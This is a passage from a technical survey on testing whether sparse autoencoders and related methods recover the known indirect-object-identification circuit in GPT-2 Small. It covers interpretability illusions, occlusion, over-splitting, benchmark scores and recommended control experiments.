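For the MLP, the readable part is what remains after removing whatever the MLP's output matrix sends to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that reaches the queries of the three name-movers. The trained direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its unreadable part, and patching the whole MLP even helps the model slightly. The residual stream direction passes both checks. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction there with an even stronger effect, which makes it hard to believe that the method had located something the MLP had learned.

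Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They point out that the good direction in the toy network also fails the check. The readable part of the third unit is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

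That number depends on using the readable part at its reduced length. Patching along a direction requires rescaling it to length one, and the readable part then has the full effect. So does the readable part of the illusory direction, because the two parts are parallel. At the reduced lengths, the illusory direction keeps more of its effect, 40%. The reply's claim that the check can't tell the two directions apart is therefore correct for this network, where the output depends on a single direction. The check is more informative for the MLP, whose output matrix can pass on 768 dimensions.

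The second objection is that the effect is too small. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only about 4% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find any structure. The original researchers respond that several components share the signal, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer. Both sides agree that the signal is easiest to find in the residual stream after layer 8. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply by Wu and colleagues, is also a co-author of the version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* published at ICLR 2024.

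In their reply, Wu and colleagues trained a direction for the order of the names in layer 8's attention heads. No single head's output was enough to change the answer. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together changed it in fewer than 20% of cases, and the output of the whole attention layer changed it in about 48%. A good latent in one S-inhibition head could therefore look useless when edited alone, which is another reason to edit a whole cross-section.

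### Comparing an edit with the true patch

A newer check doesn't require knowing which directions are readable. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares every learned intervention with patching the whole activation at the same site. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If patching the whole activation shifts the log-odds by 2 and patching only a trained direction shifts them by 3, the rest of the activation must shift them by about −1. The direction's larger effect therefore doesn't mean that it represents the variable more cleanly.

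Training for a large effect tends to find such directions. On the CausalGym benchmark, distributed alignment search scores two to three times as high as whole-activation patching, depending on model size. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared.

However, the check measures the size of an effect, which doesn't establish whether a direction is faithful. In the toy network, the illusory patch has exactly the same effect as patching all three units, so the check doesn't detect it. In the residual stream, patching the direction that had passed the other checks has a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% compared with 123.6%). An excess is a reason to look more closely, but doesn't by itself show that a direction is illusory.

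SAE edits of attention outputs are less exposed to the problem than trained directions. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden activation space has no effect on its output. A head's output matrix maps 64 dimensions to 768 and normally loses no information, although later components may not use all of the head's output. The search by Makelov and colleagues also doesn't optimize the model's answer. Methods that train a mask on the answer don't have this protection.

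An incomplete edit can still produce a combination of signals that never occurs in a normal run. Edit accuracy may not reveal this, because an edit that makes the model predict "Alice" counts as correct even if it shifts the logits twice as far as the true patch. Reporting the logit difference for both the edit and the true patch would reveal the discrepancy.

### Is the reference circuit right?

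Even a perfect intervention test can mislead if its account of the circuit is wrong. That account can easily be incomplete, because a search that patches one head at a time could miss heads that matter only when others fail, like the backup name-movers. Makelov and colleagues include the backups in their cross-section. Another solution is to hold the attention patterns or outputs of all other heads fixed during the edit, which shows the direct effect but not how the model would normally respond.

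A circuit's score depends on how the experimenter removes everything outside it. Replacing the removed parts' outputs with their average over IOI prompts could make a circuit look complete even if it left out a head that signals a repeated name. Zero ablation can make a head look necessary even when it carries no information about the names. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% therefore depends on their three-name average, and a dictionary test should use that baseline and at least one other.

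The labels on the heads can be wrong too. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs experiments to find out what each component of a circuit does, and compared its explanations with those from six published circuit analyses. Some disagreements came from problems with the published labels. Earlier work had labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently find that pattern. In 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. It may still do so where the circuit depends on it, but a dictionary shouldn't score lower because its latents for head 2.6 mostly represent something else.

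Even the list of heads varies between papers. Haklay and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small has 18 heads in six groups, which is the size of the original circuit without its eight backup heads.

They also found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could describe the IOI circuit from memory, including the layer and number of most heads. (It wrongly added heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate-token heads.) This is a problem for any study that asks a language model to label latents from IOI prompts, since the labels may match the circuit only because the model learned about it in training. The agent didn't rely on memory alone, since it did much worse when the researchers replaced most of its experimental results with noise. Still, hiding the head numbers and using a less famous task would be sensible precautions.

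Haklay and colleagues suggest a test of head groups that doesn't depend on published explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they exchanged the query and key weights, and separately the value and output weights, and used the size of the change in predictions as the distance between the heads. They then computed how tightly each group clusters, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published IOI groups in GPT-2 Small scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28. The heads in a published group are therefore similar enough to justify testing them together, but far from interchangeable.

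The IOI circuit is still useful as a reference, but the claims about it differ in how well they are supported, and some have already needed correction, such as the role of "and" in the position signal. Before concluding that a dictionary has missed a variable, an experimenter should patch the whole outputs of the same heads on the same prompts. If that has no effect, the variable may not be present in those outputs.

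### Models with a known circuit

To get a more certain reference, researchers can build the circuit into a model. They can compile a program directly into a transformer's weights, or train a network to follow a chosen algorithm internally. To train the network, they assign each variable of the algorithm to a component, such as an attention head. They then patch that component's activation from one input into a run on another, and adjust the weights until the output matches what the algorithm would give if that variable had its value from the first input.

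InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained in this way, including one with a simplified IOI circuit. It uses a stricter form of the training that also penalizes any effect from patching components outside the circuit. This prevents the parallel routes and backups that make GPT-2 Small hard to analyze.

| Reference | Known in advance | Given up |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations | Every feature direction and when it is active | A model that uses the features |
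| Compiled transformer | The algorithm and where its variables are | Learned weights and, usually, superposition |
| Transformer trained to contain a circuit | The algorithm and which component carries each variable | General training data, competing tasks, backups |
| IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small | Nothing, though interventions support it | Certainty |

In a circuit of the third kind, training fixes which head carries the position of the repeated name, but not which direction in that head's output represents it. An experimenter would still need a supervised dictionary or an edit test, but would have much less doubt about whether the variable is present.

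The larger drawback of a small single-task model is that it is less realistic. Each of its heads has one job, while most heads in GPT-2 Small have several. SAEs are supposed to separate a head's different jobs, so such a model may not test them where they are most likely to fail. Failure on a known circuit is a strong reason to distrust a dictionary method, but success there does not show how well the method would work on a general language model.

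### The minimum set of controls

A report that claims a match between a sparse dictionary and a circuit should include at least the following:

- **A frozen-decoder SAE**, with the same training data, size and sparsity, run through every test in the report with several random seeds. If the researchers pick the best of 56 trained candidates, the frozen SAE should get the same number of attempts. Claims about interpretable latents also need a frozen encoder.
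- **No edit and the true patch**, on the same heads and prompts as the SAE edit. The report should give the logit difference as well as the predicted token, and examine any edit that has a larger effect than the true patch.
- **Backup heads**, either inside the cross-section or held fixed, with a statement of which.
- **Two ablation baselines**, one of them the baseline used to establish the circuit.
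- **One prediction tested without the SAE**, by patching whole attention outputs on prompts that separate the proposed variable from the ones it normally accompanies.

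## Diagnosing a mismatch

A search may find no latent that fits S, or ten latents that each fit a small part of Pos. The dictionary may have failed, it may encode the variable in another form, or the variable may be the wrong one to look for. Experimenters need to separate these explanations only once they have patched the whole activation and found that it contains the variable and that the variable affects the answer.

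### Occlusion

Makelov and colleagues found that a variable with slightly longer directions can keep an SAE from learning latents for another variable in the same activation. They call this occlusion. Their example is the query of name-mover 10.0 at the final "to". The model uses both the IO and S names there, but their SAEs consistently learned latents for individual IO names and very few for S names.

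To rule out bad settings as the cause, they trained standard SAEs over a wide grid, with 1,024 to 8,192 latents and up to 6,000 passes through the data. The training set had 100,000 prompts, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of IO, S and Pos. They counted a name as found if some latent had an F1 of at least 0.5 for it. The ranges below cover the four dictionary sizes.

| Sparsity penalty | IO names found | S names found |
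|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81–85% | 5–10% |
| 0.2 | 38–63% | 1–6% |
| 0.04 | 4–54% | 0% |

In the supervised dictionary for this site, the IO directions are longer than the S directions, though not by much. The training loss exaggerates such differences. If a direction of length $r$ is present and a latent represents it alone, the best strength for that latent is $r - \lambda/2$, and using the latent lowers the loss by

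$$\left(r - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 .$$

If two directions had lengths of 2.5 and 2, for example, the savings with $\lambda = 2$ would be 2.25 and 1, so a direction that is 25% longer would save more than twice as much. With $\lambda = 4$, the savings would be 0.25 and 0. Length can't fully explain the missing S latents, because they are also missing at the weakest penalty, where length should matter less.

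The researchers then changed the lengths by subtracting a fraction $\alpha$ of the supervised IO direction from every activation. They trained new SAEs on the result, with 1,024 latents and a penalty of 0.2. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, fewer IO names had a matching latent and more S names did. They didn't retune any settings, so the IO directions must have prevented the SAEs from learning the S latents.

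The researchers used a toy model to test whether length alone could explain the gap. Each activation is a sum $u_i + v_j$ of two random directions in 64 dimensions, one from each of two lists, scaled so that their average lengths matched those of the IO and S directions. At an F1 threshold of 0.9, SAEs easily found a latent for every longer direction but had more trouble with the shorter ones. This difference shrank at lower thresholds and eventually disappeared. In the real queries the gap is very large even at 0.5, so I suspect length is only part of the cause.

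This evidence comes from a query, so it may help explain why edits of S failed in the name-mover queries, but it doesn't show how common occlusion is in attention outputs. The outputs of the S-inhibition heads would be a good place to test for it, since they carry both S and Pos.

### Over-splitting

In the same queries, the task-trained SAEs of Makelov and colleagues consistently split Pos into many latents, often ten or more, even though it has only two values. Each latent is active on a small set of prompts with the same name order. These sets hardly overlap, and the prompts in each set have nothing else recognisable in common. The SAEs could have used some of these latents for the missing S names.

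The split might come from overfitting, in which case it would depend on the particular training run. However, the Pos latents of SAEs trained with different random seeds were more similar than chance would predict, as were those of SAEs trained on different datasets. Overfitting therefore isn't the only cause, but similarity above chance is a weak test, so it may still contribute.

Another toy model shows that the training loss itself can favour splitting. Each activation is

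$$x = \pm\mu + n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{100}), \qquad \lVert \mu \rVert_2 = 2,$$

with the sign chosen by a coin flip. This gives two clusters that a classifier can tell apart more than 95% of the time. The obvious dictionary has one latent pointing along $\mu$ and one along $-\mu$, and an SAE with only two latents does learn it when $\lambda$ is between about 1 and 3.

But those two latents can reconstruct only one of the 100 dimensions. The average squared length of an activation is $4 + 100 = 104$, and 99 of that is noise perpendicular to $\mu$. The loss of the two-latent SAE therefore can't fall below 99. Extra latents can reconstruct some of the noise.

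To show that this is worthwhile, the researchers built an untrained SAE with 1,000 latents. For its encoder directions, they drew 1,000 random points from the same two clusters and multiplied them by a constant $\beta$. The decoder directions were the same vectors scaled to length one, and every latent had the same activation threshold of about 2.35. With $\beta$ tuned for each penalty, this SAE had a lower total loss than the best two-latent SAE at every penalty up to about 7, where the two-latent SAE is almost never active. The construction doesn't depend on a training sample, so more data wouldn't remove its advantage. SAEs that the researchers trained with many latents also ended up using many of them.

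The random latents look much like the split Pos latents. With $\beta = 0.1$, the largest value in the search, on average a latent is active for about 3% of its own cluster and 0.4% of the other cluster. Its precision for its own cluster is almost 90%, but its F1 is only about 0.06.

In real queries, the names, the place and the verb are part of what acts as the noise. A latent that covers a few ABB prompts may also capture some of these, so it could have a meaning that isn't reflected in the labels. Makelov and colleagues also caution that splitting isn't necessarily a failure, because the best sparse description of the activations may not include a single two-valued variable.

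Pooling latents can reveal a variable that is split across several of them. The experimenter uses half of the prompts to select latents with high precision for ABB, regardless of recall, then checks on the other half whether "at least one of these is active" identifies ABB prompts. The experimenter should repeat this with a frozen-decoder SAE, since a large enough pool might fit by luck. The edit test may miss the split because it chooses latents separately for each prompt. If only one of the ten is active at a time, swapping two latents can still be enough.

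### Different codes for the same names

A dictionary can also be useful without containing anything like the supervised directions. Makelov and colleagues describe several such dictionaries for IOI. We can compare them using the earlier example, in which the directions for IO, S and Pos are perpendicular and have lengths 5, 4 and 3.

Suppose the dictionary represents Mary as a direction shared by all female names plus a smaller correction:

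$$u_{\text{Mary}} = g_{\text{female}} + c_{\text{Mary}} .$$

If the gender latent and Mary's correction are perpendicular and have lengths 4 and 3, their sum, the IO = Mary direction, has length 5. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the gender latent and only 0.6 with the correction, so matching latents by direction would select the wrong one. Matching by F1 would select the correction, which is active exactly when Mary is the IO name. Changing Mary to Alice takes two changes, to swap the corrections, but changing Mary to Tom takes four because the gender latents have to be swapped too. If the search is limited to two changes, it would swap the gender latents, since that gets closer to the target than swapping the corrections, and the result would combine the male latent with Mary's correction.

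The dictionary may also encode names in overlapping pairs. If the 216 names are arranged in a circle and every two neighbours share a latent, each name belongs to two pairs and is represented by the sum of their directions. The latent shared by Mary and Alice is active on all Mary prompts and equally often on Alice prompts, so its precision for Mary is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. This F1 is below a threshold of 0.8, but it rises to 1 if the experimenter accepts "Mary or Alice" as a label. Replacing Mary with either of her neighbours takes two changes, and replacing her with any of the other 213 names takes four. In general, if each name belongs to $m$ groups of $g$ names, the F1 for a single name is $2/(g+1)$ and an edit can need up to $2m$ changes. If the group directions are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between a name's vector and each of its group directions is $1/\sqrt{m}$.

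The last code in the comparison is the familiar useless one, with a latent for every combination of IO, S and Pos.

| Code | Highest cosine with IO = Mary | Highest F1 for IO = Mary | Latents changed to replace Mary | Share of reconstruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per value | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Gender plus correction | 0.8 (gender latent) | 1 | 2 (female name) or 4 (male) | 18% or 50% |
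| Overlapping pairs | 0.71 | 0.67 | 2 (neighbour) or 4 (others) | 25% or 50% |
| One latent per prompt type | 0.71 | below 0.01 | 2 | 100% |

Cosine similarity gives the pair code and the useless code the same score. F1 distinguishes them, but the pair code would also fail at the usual threshold. The control test gives the most sensible result, as long as the experimenter allows four changes and reports the edit magnitude.

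Makelov and colleagues think that their task-trained and full-distribution SAEs resemble overlapping groups of names more than the other codes. If so, scores for single names make these dictionaries look worse than they are. The gated and TopK SAEs may be closer to one latent per name, since they did well with only two changes. Moving an activation halfway to the new name may also often be enough to change the model's answer.

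### Missing latents for rare names

An SAE trained on general text may not have learned the variable. Kissane and colleagues suggest this as a reason their reconstructions preserve IOI in the middle layers but not in the late ones. Their explanation, which they didn't test, is that the middle layers may need only general latents, such as "this token is a repeat", which are active in all kinds of text. The late layers may need a separate latent for each name, such as "the name X is next". Each of these is rarely active, so the SAE has few examples to learn it from.

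Makelov and colleagues' latent labels give the idea some support, since name latents are common in the late heads. Name latents also dominate the duplicate-token heads in layer 0, so the same explanation might cover that layer's failure.

However, the later-layer SAEs do have name latents. Kissane and colleagues found a relatively large number of them among 30 random latents in each of the later layers. Their layer 10 SAE also has latents that suppress a token from earlier in the text, and these rely most on head 10.7, a negative name-mover. This complicates their other suspicion, that the late SAEs lack latents for the negative name-movers. Any latents missing from these layers are probably those for particular names.

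If a head copies a particular name less than once per million activations, the training data for its single-head SAE contains fewer than 250 examples of this, and Makelov and colleagues would discard a latent that responds only to that name as dead.

Synthetic data confirm that both large numbers and rarity can cause trouble. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, built activations with 768 dimensions, the same number as a whole-layer attention output in GPT-2 Small. Each activation was a sum of about 60 features from a known list. They measured the average cosine similarity between the learned directions and the true ones, here with all features equally common:

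| Features in the list | Standard SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| about 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| about 6,000 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| about 9,000 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| about 12,000 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Recovery also got worse when a few features were common and most were rare. These numbers don't apply directly to GPT-2 Small, because its attention SAEs have far fewer active latents and nobody knows how many features its attention layers have.

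An experimenter can test for missing latents by sorting the names by their frequency in the SAE's training text. If coverage is the problem, reconstructions and edits should work for John and fail for rare names. It also helps to patch in only the error term from the counterfactual prompt, which gives the activation

$$\hat a(p_s) + \varepsilon(p_t) .$$

If the model then answers with the new name, the latents miss information that later layers use. Occlusion could produce the same result, so this test works best alongside the comparison of common and rare names.

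### The wrong variables

The mismatch may also come from the labels. Testing a supervised dictionary reveals some bad choices of labels, as it did when they were simply the first, second and third names. But several sets of labels can pass these tests, and Makelov and colleagues warn in their preprint that picking the wrong set could mean judging a sparse dictionary by an unsuitable standard.

A wrong label doesn't always cause a low score, as the case of Pos and the word "and" shows. The warning sign is a latent that affects the answer and whose example texts share a property missing from the labels. The experimenter should then treat that property as a candidate label and patch whole activations from prompts that distinguish it from the old one. If the new label explains the results better, the experimenter should rebuild the supervised dictionary before scoring the SAE again.

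Makelov and colleagues expect the features behind practically important tasks to be quite complex from a human standpoint, so this kind of mismatch may be hard to avoid outside simple tasks like IOI.

### From symptom to test

Several causes can be present at once. In the queries of head 10.0, S is occluded and Pos is split.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the whole activation has no effect | The variable is absent or unused at this site | Recheck the reference circuit, including backup heads |
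| Many latents for one variable, almost none for another at the same site | Occlusion | Subtract the first variable's supervised directions, retrain, and look for latents for the second |
| Many latents with high precision and low recall for the same value | Over-splitting | Pool them and compute F1 on new prompts |
| Low F1 for single values, but edits work with a few more changes | A different code | Allow four or six changes and compare the edit magnitude with the supervised edit |
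| Edits work, but remove nearly the whole reconstruction | Latents for whole prompt types, or overwriting | Compare the edit magnitude with the supervised edit at a site with several variables |
| Edits fail even when they swap every active latent | Poor coverage | Patch the error term alone, and compare common with rare names |
| The supervised dictionary also does badly, or influential latents fit none of the labels | Wrong attributes | Patch whole activations from prompts that separate the candidate labels |

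The test for occlusion takes the most effort because it requires training new SAEs. It also works only if the experimenter already has good supervised directions for the stronger variable.

### Do newer training methods help?

Gated and TopK SAEs clearly improved control over IO and Pos, so any splitting that remains in them doesn't prevent good edits. The evidence on occlusion is much weaker, because the comparison of SAE types left out S, the occluded variable, and the grid for head 10.0 used a sparsity penalty, which TopK SAEs don't have. Occlusion may still occur in TopK SAEs, since they have to choose a few latents and longer directions reduce the reconstruction error more.

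ConSDL, a larger change proposed by Choi and colleagues, replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse combination of latents for each activation. It then recalculates the strengths of the chosen latents without the penalty, which corrects shrinkage, and uses those strengths to update the directions. An extra term discourages latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

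ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including those with long lists and many rare features. On activations from vision and language models, its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across random seeds than the average of six types of SAE, and its latent strengths were 35.9% more consistent. Better strengths alone wouldn't have been enough, since recalculating them for the TopK SAE with about 12,000 latents while keeping its directions left the correlation with the true strengths at 0.02.

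This is promising for coverage, but I see less reason to expect it to help with the other two failures, splitting and occlusion. The extra term applies only to latents that are active on the same input, and the split Pos latents mostly aren't. Consistency across seeds doesn't rule out splitting, since the split latents were already similar across seeds. As for occlusion, ConSDL still uses a sparsity penalty to choose the active latents, so shorter directions remain at a disadvantage.

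Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give reason to worry that sparser SAEs could make occlusion worse. They evaluated hundreds of SAEs and measured each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input. The most dominant latents were less interpretable and more often near-duplicates. Sparser SAEs concentrated more of the activation in a few latents, a trend that held for 17 of the 18 combinations of size and type they tested in GPT-2 Small. Zhang and Wang leave open whether extra sparsity separates concepts more finely or merely suppresses the less dominant concepts.

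For IOI, SAEs with fewer active latents gave better edits of IO and Pos, which is a reason to choose them. Researchers could first repeat the count of IO and S names in the queries of head 10.0. If sparser SAEs capture even fewer S names there, their better edits come with a poorer representation of S, which the model uses.

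## Applying the tests to other methods and models

Researchers have also compared other decompositions with known circuits, in GPT-2 Small and other models, and the evidence varies in strength. Some studies show only resemblance, meaning that a learned unit behaves like a previously described component. Others show agreement about heads, meaning that a method picks out the heads of a known circuit, regardless of what it has learned about their contents. The strictest standard is causal control, which requires that changing the learned units changes the model's answer in the way expected from the circuit.

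### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores a variable

Part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) measures causal control. Each task has a small algorithm that a model might use to solve it, with named variables such as the carry in two-digit addition.

Of the prompts 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, only the first requires a carry. If the algorithm takes the carry from the second prompt and everything else from the first, it outputs 32 instead of 42. To make the corresponding change in the network, the experimenter sets the features that supposedly represent the carry to their values from the run on 30 + 47 and leaves the rest of the activation as it was for 17 + 25. The edit succeeds if the network also outputs 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output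 after these changes.

Makelov and colleagues' edit accuracy checks whether an edit produces the same answer that the model gives after a true patch. The benchmark uses a different target, so a low score on it can also mean that the model doesn't use the proposed algorithm.

Some of the prompt pairs test whether a method can separate two variables. In the multiple-choice tasks, the algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. For example, the right answer might be fourth in the original question and second in the other, with different option letters in each question. Editing the position should make the model output the letter of the second option in the original question, while editing the letter should make it output the right letter from the other question. Replacing the whole activation at a single place in the model can't produce both results.

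### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) assumes that a variable occupies a few directions of an activation, which needn't coincide with the network's own coordinates. Let $h_b$ and $h_c$ be the activations for the original and the counterfactual prompt. The $k$ rows of a matrix $R$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The edited activation is

$$h' = h_b + R^\top R\,(h_c - h_b),$$

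which replaces the part of $h_b$ in those $k$ directions with the corresponding part of $h_c$. Training starts from random directions and adjusts them until the edited model gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible.

The swap works best when different variables have perpendicular directions. In the two-dimensional example used for the supervised dictionary, Mary with John had the activation (7, 4), Alice with John had (3, 4), and Alice with Bob had (1, 2). Changing Mary to Alice moves the activation along (1, 0). If the original prompt contains Mary and John and the counterfactual contains Alice and John, a swap in that direction gives the correct activation, (3, 4). With Alice and Bob as the counterfactual, it gives (1, 4) instead, because changing John to Bob also moves the activation partly along (1, 0). The supervised dictionary avoids this problem by subtracting one name's direction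 and adding another's.

Mueller and colleagues compare DAS with three sets of features not fitted to the variable: the raw dimensions of the activation, its principal components, and the latents of public SAEs. For each set, they train a mask that selects which features to swap. The masks and DAS use the same kind of supervision, but only DAS also learns the directions.

### SAE latents did no better than raw dimensions

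These are average accuracies over layers, in percent, for some of the variables. The last column swaps the whole activation.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Raw dimensions | SAE latents | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, science questions | Gemma-2-2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Answer position, questions about colours | Gemma-2-2B | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
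| | Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Carry in addition | Gemma-2-2B | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Country of a city | Gemma-2-2B | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |

The benchmark includes SAE scores for 16 combinations of model and variable. DAS has the best average in 15 of them, and raw dimensions beat SAE latents in all 16. If each method is scored at its best layer instead, SAE latents beat raw dimensions in three cases, each by one point. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than raw dimensions for locating these variables.

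This evidence about causal control is unfavourable to SAEs. In the city task, SAE edits of the country score no better on average than an edit that does nothing, which scores about 50%, as it does in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test. However, the score doesn't account for how many features a mask selects. A mask over thousands of raw dimensions can combine many of them, so its success doesn't show that any single dimension represents the variable. Makelov and colleagues' test allows only two changes per head, and SAEs could rank differently on it.

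The SAE scores also don't cover attention outputs on indirect object identification (IOI). They come from residual-stream SAEs for Gemma and Llama, on multiple-choice questions, addition and facts about cities. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues edit the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small but don't test an SAE there. They fit a linear formula for the logit difference, like that of Wang and colleagues. The score is the mean squared error between the formula's prediction and the edited network's logit difference, so lower is better.

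| Features swapped | Position of S | Identity of S |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Raw dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

The best assignment of whole heads puts position in 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and identity in 8.10. This fits Kissane and colleagues' analysis, in which position information reached a name-mover through 8.6. Swapping parts of heads works better, so the two variables are not fully separated by head. An error of 2.20 still corresponds to about 1.5 logits, which is large when the task's average logit difference is about 3.5. Wang and colleagues' formula fitted averages over many prompts, so some of the error may be ordinary variation between prompts.

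An SAE row would be easy to add to this table, since Makelov and colleagues have already trained SAEs for these four heads. The test would be harder than theirs because the hidden test set contains names that don't occur in the training prompts. A dictionary that had learned one latent for each training name would have no latents for the new names.

### The 2025 shared task

A public competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team entered the part on causal variables, with two methods that add a nonlinear function to DAS. In Llama, the simpler method raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country, and from 63% to 72% for its language. Gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller, and accuracy on the carry in addition didn't improve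 (53%, compared with 54% for DAS). The team submitted no SAEs and no results for IOI.

These results are also about causal control, but a more flexible method needs stricter control experiments. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods may find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have, because the method can learn to compute the variable itself. Training the same method on a network with random weights would help detect this.

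### Finding circuit heads with discrete codes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) used an SAE to find the heads of a circuit rather than the variables inside them. Their method compares prompts that need the circuit with similar prompts that don't. For IOI, the second set replaces the repeated name with a third name, so no name is a clear answer.

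1. Run the model on 250 prompts of each kind, and average each head's output over all tokens.
2. Train one SAE for all heads on only ten of the prompts. It has 200 latents, fewer than the 768 dimensions of its input.
3. For each head and prompt, record only which latent is most active. The number of that latent is the head's code for that prompt.
4. For each head, count the codes that occur only in prompts that need the circuit. Heads with high counts form the predicted circuit.

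A second version counts pairs of codes that occur together in two heads. O'Neill and Bui measure success with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For single heads, this is the probability that a random head from the known circuit ranks above a random head from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. They compare their results with those of ACDC, an earlier automatic method that tries removing the model's connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters.

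| Known circuit | Codes of single heads | Codes of pairs | ACDC, single heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 Small | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Python docstrings, four-layer model | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The scores for codes use the same settings on all three tasks, and the ACDC scores use the better of two ablation types. The SAE method takes seconds, while ACDC can take hours. The SAE method also found both negative name-movers, which ACDC found only at settings that let in many irrelevant heads.

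This is good agreement about heads but weak evidence that the SAE found the right variables. A simpler method without an SAE ranks heads by how much their average output differs between the two kinds of prompts. With ten prompts, it did worse than the SAE's codes. With about 500, it reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and greater-than, nearly the same as the SAE. On docstrings, more prompts made it worse. The SAE's own results on IOI and greater-than declined when O'Neill and Bui trained it on more than about ten prompts, which we wouldn't expect if its success depended on learning the model's features well.

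On the greater-than task, an SAE's latents separated prompts by century almost perfectly, but much less clearly by the two-digit starting year, which the answer depends on. A method can therefore find many of the right heads without representing the variable that those heads pass on.

For IOI, O'Neill and Bui kept the outputs of 40 predicted heads and replaced those of all other heads with outputs from prompts in which the other name is repeated. The logit difference was 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model and −2.23 for random sets of 40 heads. The 26 heads of the published circuit gave 4.11. These results confirm that the chosen heads matter together, but they don't test the codes, because O'Neill and Bui kept or replaced whole heads.

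### Many small heads in place of a few large ones

Unlike an SAE, the low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) of He and colleagues replaces the attention layer itself. Each unit has its own value and output weights, but these handle only one number per token. If $A_{ij}$ is the unit's attention from token $i$ to token $j$, its strength and its contribution to the output are

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v^\top x_j), \qquad o_i = z_i\, w_o .$$

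The vector $w_v$ determines what the unit reads, and $w_o$ the single direction it writes in. In each layer of Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of these units replace the 12 original heads, and only the 64 strongest contribute at any token. Training adjusts all the weights so that the units' combined output matches the original layer's.

There are fewer separate attention patterns than outputs because the units share query and key weights in groups of 64, which leaves 96 patterns per layer. He and colleagues shared the weights because patterns with fewer than 64 dimensions performed much worse, and giving every unit its own 64-dimensional weights would have taken too many computing resources. The patterns differ from those of the original heads. Fixing the query and key weights to those of the original heads raised the unexplained variance from 11.3% to 12.4%.

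He et al. used path patching to find units that affect particular tasks, and compared them with head types known from earlier work. They found induction, name-mover, copy-suppression and successor units. A successor unit in layer 6 attends to the previous number and predicts the next one. A copy-suppression unit in layer 8 attends to the earlier subject of a sentence and makes repeating it less likely, much like the negative name-movers in GPT-2 Small. Some induction units are very specific, such as one for last names.

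Path patching gives causal evidence that these units matter, but He and colleagues identify their roles by resemblance. They don't swap a unit for "Mary" with one for "Alice" and compare the result with a true patch. The results for heads also agree to some extent. Heads 5.0 and 5.7 share the induction unit for "you", and path patching of the original model ranks them first and third for their contribution to induction.

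The units don't reproduce the whole induction circuit, because early attempts to find units linked by Q- or K-composition failed. Most units were also inactive, and SAEs trained on the same attention outputs had the same problem.

The detailed counts by He and colleagues suggest that mixing across heads is more common than their main figure of about 25% implies. They counted how many original heads it takes to account for more than 90% of each unit. About half of the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, and the remaining quarter needed three or more. The 25% may refer only to this last group.

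### Transcoders on greater-than

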